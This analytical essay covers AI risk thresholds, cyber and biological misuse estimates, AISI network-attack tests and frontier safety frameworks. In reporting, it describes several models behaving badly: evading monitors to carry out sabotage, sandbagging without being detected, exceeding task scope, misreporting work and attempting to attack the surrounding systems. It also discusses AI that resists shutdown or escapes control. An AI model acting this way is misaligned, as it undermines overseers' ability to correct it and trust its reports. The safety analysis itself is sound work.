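For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in April 2026, would add 10 per cent more attempts if anyone could use it. Of those 5,000 extra attempts, 60 per cent would succeed, adding 3,000 successful attacks and $12 billion of harm. Across ten types of attack, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

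They then adjust this total for how the developer releases the model:

| Who can use the model | Exposure, relative to a public service | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also modify it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
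| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

When access is limited to vetted customers, the exposure figure is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and highest for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers.

Most of these numbers are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They start from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose their own figures for how that total divides among the ten types of attack, how much AI would add to each, and how far each kind of release would reduce exposure. They also left out any benefit from defenders' use of AI. If AI helped defenders prevent three-quarters of the extra harm from phishing, fraud and other common attacks, the total extra harm would fall to about $31 billion.

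The total also depends little on what the model can do. The 60 per cent success rate comes from an AISI test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. A model that never completed it would still cause an estimated $49.9 billion of extra harm, because most of the total comes from assumed increases in common attacks. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing one model than for deciding which models are dangerous.

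Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. To bring yearly harm below that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. The law applies the figure to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference point. The figure is also a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, not a safe level. Their formula cannot be used to find a safe level either, because it assumes that halving exposure halves the harm, however low exposure already is.

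### Simulated attacks on company networks

The test behind the 60 per cent figure is called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. The results for successive models resemble the ten-step example:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | None |
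| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a smaller token budget than the other models, so its figure is not strictly comparable. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

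Anterola and colleagues propose that developers should strengthen safeguards once a model first completes the attack within 100 million tokens, because the first success marks "a genuine capability-regime transition". A first success is easier to agree on than a threshold such as 5 per cent, but when it occurs depends partly on how many attempts the testers make. A model with a 3 per cent chance of success would fail ten times in a row about three-quarters of the time, and even one with a 26 per cent chance would do so about one time in twenty. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and to use a lower confidence bound, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But under the statistical method it specifies, a single success always puts that bound above zero.

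The test also shows that multiplying plausible estimates can give a badly wrong result. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated chances of success for eight phases of a similar attack and got 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the 60 per cent that AISI measured. They don't explain the gap. The estimates may have missed ways in which the phases depend on one another, but they were also made for a different scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller business. AISI's network was also probably easier to attack than a real one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that nobody was defending the network and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

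AISI then built harder tests, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated company had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

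That cost comes from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the company had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. Some Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or human guidance could well have improved it.

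Steady improvement could look much like a sudden jump from no successes to all successes. In the ten-step example, raising the chance of success at each step from 70 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 3 to 90 per cent. The new models may still have made a sudden jump, since AISI saw them carry out original security research, which it had not seen before.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that, for cyberattacks, "no known safe level" means that no single level of AI capability is safe for every network. The model nearly completed the attack on the weakly defended network but never broke into the hardened one. Each network can withstand AI up to some level of capability, but that level varies, just as the dose of radiation that injures tissue varies between people. As models improve, they can break into more networks.

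Unlike people exposed to radiation, network owners can raise their own thresholds by improving their security, but they may not have long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. For common fraud, lead exposure may be a better comparison, because giving each of millions of scammers a little more help probably does a little more harm, although this is still an assumption that has not been measured.

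### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons but declined to put numbers in it. Researchers can check an estimate of cybercrime against breach reports and insurance claims. But almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities but have no data to test their estimates against.

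An attack can be divided into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI models already help a great deal with planning and published knowledge, but the main obstacles at several later stages are materials, equipment and practical skill. If nine steps of an attack are certain to succeed and the tenth has a 5 per cent chance, the whole attack has a 5 per cent chance. Similarly, more help with planning may barely change the overall risk. However, treating an obstacle as a single step underestimates the chance of success if an attacker can get past it in several ways, and laboratory automation may weaken the practical obstacles over time.

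The available tests don't settle how much models help overall. Some written tests of biological knowledge are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic ran trials closer to the whole process and scored the protocols people produced. Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall. Anterola and colleagues concluded that no existing test covers the whole process, is hard enough for current models and has the backing of several companies.

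### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

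Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. At growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but chance could explain either difference. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62.

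The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few participants did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

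The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is consistent with AI helping a little at each step but too few people finishing for the difference to show at the end, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation between access to AI and success. The evidence is weak because the researchers randomly assigned access but not the amount of use, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see techniques more than to read about them.

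The results don't show what AI could do for a determined attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But the participants were novices, they had only eight weeks, and the models were from mid-2025. The researchers warned against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

The biological risk from AI most resembles the cancer risk from low doses of radiation. AI may already make an attack slightly more likely, but the effect is too small or too rare for existing studies to detect. The comparison is imperfect because radiation researchers can extrapolate from people who received high doses, while nobody has comparable data on biological attacks. Even the estimated risk at high levels of AI capability is therefore a guess.

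### When developers cannot rule out a danger

Developers have had to release models without this evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues describe the decision as provisional and precautionary. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and the next month with GPT-5. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached the threshold.

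In February 2026 OpenAI extended this approach to hacking. According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the company treated the model as "high" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "critical", the highest level in the company's safety policy. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level.

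These decisions change who has to prove that a model is above or below a limit. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task, and its only evidence is Hong and colleagues' estimate that the chance is 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If the company acts only once it has shown that the model at least doubles the chance, it doesn't add the safeguards, because the best estimate is below 2. If it acts unless it can rule out a doubling, it adds them, because 2 is within the range. Under this second rule, a larger trial with the same estimate but a range of 1.1 to 1.8 would let the company release the model without the safeguards.

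The second rule gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, whereas the first rewards them for testing less thoroughly. The second rule resembles the ICRP's use of the linear model for low doses of radiation, which also treats a possible harm as real for practical purposes. But it can impose burdens with no benefit. Filters may hinder legitimate biologists, and if the evidence is poor enough, the rule will require them on almost any capable model.

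The pattern probably appeared in 2025 because simple tests no longer gave much reassurance. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests, because a model that clearly fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. If the model passes, they recommend harder and more realistic tests until testers are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Models now do well on many of the easy tests in biology. On one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for experts. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, but it means testers can no longer point to failure on easy tests as evidence that it can't.

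Developers still have to decide what counts as ruling out a capability. When Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reached its next biological threshold, which concerns help for expert teams, it called the evidence "less clear" but did not treat either model as having crossed the threshold. Developers have also treated being unable to rule out a capability as a trigger for safeguards, not as a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards and then released their models.

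### Loss of control

Misuse needs a person who wants to do harm, whereas loss of control means that AI systems themselves act in harmful ways that people can no longer correct or stop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineers don't suit AI well. Those methods assume that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. But AI systems work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. In the worst cases, the harm could also be irreversible.

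An irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can estimate its frequency by counting. Suppose each new generation of AI carries either a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, and an analyst considers the two equally likely. She would learn little from fifty safe generations. The chance of that record is 95 per cent if the risk is low and 61 per cent if it is high, so her probability that the risk is low should rise from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent. Yet if the risk is high, those fifty generations carried a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. With ordinary cyberattacks, a tenfold difference in risk would show up in the number of victims long before then.

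Small failures can provide some warning of a large one if they have the same causes. But a system might behave well in every small test and fail only when it has more freedom or power, so a good record in low-stakes tests is weak evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are high.

Restricting access also protects people less from loss of control than from misuse. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model only the developer's staff can use causes almost no harm through cyber misuse. The same model could still escape control inside the company, perhaps while doing the company's own research.

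Anterola and colleagues look at AI that speeds up AI research, rather than trying to estimate this kind of harm. Such AI could make loss of control more likely because new systems would arrive faster than people could understand them. They propose a trigger for when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times an earlier trend for at least three months. On an index of benchmark scores, progress from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4.

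The factor of five comes from the companies' own published thresholds, so it reflects what they had already accepted and is not evidence that progress at four times the old rate is safe. The measure also can detect faster progress only after a more capable model exists, and that model can speed up work on its successor.

If there is a level of capability beyond which people could no longer correct an AI system, loss of control is most like the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which has a threshold at an unknown point. But capability might not be the right measure. A very capable system that accepts correction could be safer than a weaker one that resists it, and the critical level would then depend on how developers train and supervise each system. Either way, the lack of a disaster so far offers limited reassurance, because much of the rise in capability is recent and the harm could take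 time to appear.

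## How well do capability thresholds work as limits?

AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities even though nobody knows where the danger begins. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes these thresholds as points that "require new mitigations", so they are triggers for adding safeguards. They work as limits only if the company has to stop when its safeguards fall short.

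### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from one broad instruction |
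| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

Reaching OpenAI's High capability threshold triggers requirements for safeguards. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI may release a model at that level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is stronger security.

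The Critical threshold is stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The threshold is therefore a limit until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, and then becomes a trigger. It is not a red line, because safeguards can lift the limit.

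The phrase "sufficiently minimize" allows OpenAI to stop reducing risk at some point, although it sounds like a minimisation goal. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable, so the group must assess safeguards without a complete risk threshold.

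### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some of these areas.

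A model below every level is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", so Google DeepMind may develop and release it without further safeguards under this policy. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company may release it once it judges the residual risk acceptable. It can use the model internally or develop it further without making that judgement, as long as security is good enough to protect the model from theft. The company can accept less security than it recommends, for instance if its protection matches what others apply to similar models.

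Google DeepMind's framework has no level that requires a halt to development because of capability alone, so as written it is weaker than OpenAI's. But it also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These provide a safety margin similar to that of a factory owner who starts work on a new filter at 7 units when the limit is 10.

Under both frameworks, the company decides how much residual risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, was positive about the lower levels but found that the policy still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

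### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first test of what a company does when a model reaches the highest threshold in the company's policy. In July 2026, before anyone had rated Astra, other OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore tightening its security in response to both the break-in and Astra's rating.

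| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical |
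| 3 September | Began to release Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which experts had the model try to attack a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

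It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for Astra work that fell short of the new controls. Eleven days later, some of the model's training and testing was continuing under those controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

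OpenAI has two possible defences. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the duty to halt arguably applies only to a model that has reached that level. The controls it announced on 7 August may also count as the safeguards it had to specify, in which case the duty ended almost immediately. The framework's wording implies that OpenAI had not written a standard for the Critical level by April 2025. The company therefore had to write the standard under pressure, with a valuable model waiting, and then decide whether it had met it.

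The threshold still had consequences. OpenAI disclosed its concern the day after it reached its conclusion, and 27 days passed before the release began. The company extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the use being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. But the Hugging Face break-in prompted the two-week pause and many of the security changes, so the threshold was not the only cause of OpenAI's precautions.

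### Were the safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

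1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real figure could be much lower, because the test used requests designed to be hard to refuse and the released product has further layers of protection. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal. Whether the residual risk is acceptable depends on how many attackers try, how many attempts the other layers block and how much harm each success does, so a refusal rate alone cannot establish it. OpenAI has published no figure for how much of that harm it will accept.

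However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of Astra's release that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI argued that the model was also less likely to break safety restrictions of its own accord. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems, whereas Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of runs. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that a lack of failures in tests does not show that a model is reliable everywhere.

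OpenAI now regularly releases models rated Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is also rated Critical.

### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those releases, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported in late September that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

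The decision to stop GPT-6.1 was based on a judgement about how the model behaved. A capability threshold can't explain it, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market at the Critical level, and so was GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

The framework allows such a judgement. Its list of possible safeguards against a model that acts harmfully on its own includes evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, even vague ones. If GPT-6.1 failed that test, OpenAI held it back under the framework's requirement for sufficient safeguards. OpenAI may instead have applied a looser standard of quality, since a model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a possible danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later said only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

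Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how firm the standard is. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but readers can't check this without scores to compare.

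The episode supports having rules about both behaviour and capability. GPT-6.1 was not necessarily more capable than the models before and after it, so a rule based only on capability would have treated all three alike.

### The case for fixed limits

The strongest reason to fix a limit in advance is that companies judge risk badly when money is at stake. Suppose a company has spent $1 billion on a model and expects a rival to release a similar one next month. If its managers decide only then how much risk is acceptable, they have a strong incentive to conclude that this model's risk is tolerable. If they had published a limit a year earlier, they would have to break or change it in public to release a model that exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues list this protection against motivated reasoning as an advantage of thresholds.

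A limit can also help everyone prepare. Engineers know which safeguards they will need, and investors know that a release may be late. Outsiders can check compliance if they can measure what the company measures, as an inspector does with a factory's emissions.

OpenAI's thresholds provide only some of these advantages. To reach Critical in cybersecurity, a model must find and exploit flaws in "many" well-defended systems, but the framework does not specify how many. OpenAI also bases its final decision on all the evidence, not on one score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also said the framework was unclear about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

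Some vagueness in capability thresholds is hard to avoid, because a precise threshold can be easier to enforce without protecting people any better. If the threshold were a score of 80 per cent on a certain test, a company could train its model to score 79, and a better test might come along within months. The percentage of hacking tasks a model completes is also much less directly related to actual harm than a concentration of lead is.

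Outside checks are limited too. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's capabilities if it decides they are warranted and if they are available and feasible. The tests may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In adversarial tests, Astra could also deliberately underperform without being detected. If a future model did this of its own accord, a company could honestly but wrongly report that the model was below a threshold.

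### Capability and risk

Even if capabilities were measured perfectly, a capability threshold would control risk only indirectly. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and a simplified calculation shows how a company could do this.

Suppose society will accept at most one additional successful biological attack in 1,000 years because of AI, and that 20 groups attempt an attack each year. If AI raises each group's chance of success by u, and safeguards let through a fraction s of the groups, the extra risk each year is

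20 × s × u

With no safeguards (s = 1), this stays at or below 0.001 only if u is at most 1 in 20,000. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten (s = 0.1), u can be as high as 1 in 2,000. The capability threshold is then the point at which a model would give a group that much help.

The calculation also shows how a threshold can go out of date while the model stays the same. The extra risk doubles if the number of groups doubles to 40, and rises tenfold if somebody finds a way around the safeguards. A company that checks only whether a model has crossed the capability threshold will miss both changes.

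No one can measure most of these quantities either. Anterola and colleagues found the same problem with a similar formula for biological weapons and declined to put numbers into it. The derivation is still useful because it forces a company to state its assumptions. A critic can argue that 20 groups is too low, but has nothing specific to dispute if the company says only that its safeguards are sufficient.

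A capability that crosses a danger threshold can also be beneficial. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical because of its ability to find software flaws, but said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker has begun to fix them. An absolute limit on that capability would have prevented this. A threshold that only triggers restricted access allows defensive use, but it requires trusting the company to choose its customers well. Critical thresholds therefore make more sense as a reason for scrutiny than as a ban, at least for capabilities that help defenders as much as attackers.

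### Just below the line

As with any limit, a company whose model is below a capability threshold doesn't have to do anything more. Google DeepMind makes this explicit in its rule. Its stated reason is that such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to serious harm, but this assumes it has put the levels in the right place. If risk rises smoothly with capability, as in the example of the ten-step project, a model just below a level is nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

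With a single threshold, a company could go from no special safeguards to the full set because of a one-point difference in a test. Intermediate levels, such as Google DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Levels, make each jump smaller. Google DeepMind also says that its wider safety practices apply to models below the levels and that it may add stricter safeguards for other reasons.

But adding more levels does not give a company a continuing reason to look for cheap improvements. Suppose an extra filter costs $50,000 a year and would prevent an expected $2 million of harm from a model just below the lowest level. Neither framework requires the company to install it, but a duty like ALARP would, because the filter costs far less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

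### The incentive not to find out

A costly limit also gives a company a reason to avoid finding out that its model has exceeded it. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of showing that the model is over the limit. The expected cost of testing is $301 million if exceeding the limit means a year's delay costing $1 billion, but $16 million if it only means installing $50 million of safeguards. A company that cares only about money would therefore be much more willing to test under the milder rule.

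Astra fits this pattern. OpenAI announced that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, two days before releasing it, so the announcement did not threaten the release. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion if Critical had meant it could never sell the model. But OpenAI gave its first warning, on 7 August, before it had conclusive evidence, and that warning led to delays and extra spending.

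The obvious remedy is to have outsiders run the test, or to require the company to act unless it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Outside testers would not gain billions of dollars by stopping early, but they need access to the model without its safeguards and enough computing power to find out what it can do. Heavy penalties for hiding a result would also help, but they would not apply to a test the company never ran unless the law required that test.

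### Thresholds that move

Companies can also change a threshold when a model approaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced this rule with a halt that lasts until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) criticised this change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noting that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies covered it.

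In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, after OpenAI had already said that Astra might be at that level. When the company designated Astra two weeks later, it used the 2025 definition of Critical.

Revising a framework does not always weaken it. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the latest added levels below the existing ones. OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and its new monitoring requirements were stricter than before. A company should change its rules when it discovers a new danger, and a policy that could never change would soon be useless in such a fast-moving field.

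A revision is better judged by who approves it and when it takes effect. A company could promise that any new limit will protect people at least as well as the old one, as American drinking water law requires of regulators. Or it could agree to apply any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. Its managers could then still correct a mistaken threshold, but they could not use the change to clear a model that had already exceeded the old one.

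### How marginal risk can hide growth

When marginal risk is measured against a baseline that rises with each release, total risk can grow quickly even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 10 per cent to the existing risk. The first release can raise the risk from 100 units to 110, and the next can raise it from 110 to 121. If every release adds the full 10 per cent, the risk reaches 259 units after ten releases and 673 after twenty, although every company has obeyed the rule.

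A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one for its High threshold in biology, which compares the help a model gives with that of tools available in 2021. New models are still compared with those tools, however many models other companies release.

OpenAI's baseline for deciding on safeguards depends partly on what other companies do. Its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the risk from their models, and the framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, find that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its protection stronger than the other developer's, but this still allows a large reduction. If a rival's filters stopped 50 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle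 let the share its own filters stop fall from 95 per cent to 60.

Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do when it judges residual risk, and notes that a release adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release decision. When anyone can download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own gives up the benefits and protects almost nobody. But the argument depends on the other model being a true substitute, because a new model that is cheaper or easier to use might attract attackers who would not have used the existing one.

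A regulator could measure both the marginal risk of each release and the total risk the whole industry has added since a fixed baseline. If the total passed an agreed level, the regulator would have to act, even if no single release appeared to be the cause. Companies cannot easily do this on their own because none of them controls the total.

### Red lines and limits on superintelligence

Some campaigners want prohibitions that apply regardless of safeguards. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call's examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

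OpenAI treats the second example, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, differently. Its framework classes this ability as a "research category", which means that OpenAI is still studying how dangerous it is. If the danger becomes clearer, OpenAI plans to make it a tracked category with its own thresholds and safeguards.

Red lines don't require an estimate of how much risk is acceptable, which makes them attractive when an error would be irreversible. They work best for uses that people can easily identify and do without. Few people need an AI system to control nuclear weapons, but almost every ability that helps a model improve itself is also useful for ordinary programming. Banning those abilities would therefore either cover much useful software or require a fine distinction, which would reopen the arguments about where to set thresholds. A ban on self-improvement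 itself would be narrower, but might apply only after the damage was done.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may surpass them. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI's reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

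The proposed measure is perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

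Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve and does not reach its maximum as quickly as an exam score. But its value depends on which text a company uses and how it divides that text into pieces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

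Perplexity is a less direct measure of potential harm than the capabilities in OpenAI's own framework. How well a model predicts text doesn't establish whether it can attack a network or will obey its users. OpenAI partly addresses this by suggesting that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model. That could be a demanding test, because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But the proposal contains no number for either measure, and InfoCom notes that it doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

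### What the law fixes

The law has begun to make companies' thresholds binding, but mostly lets the companies choose them.

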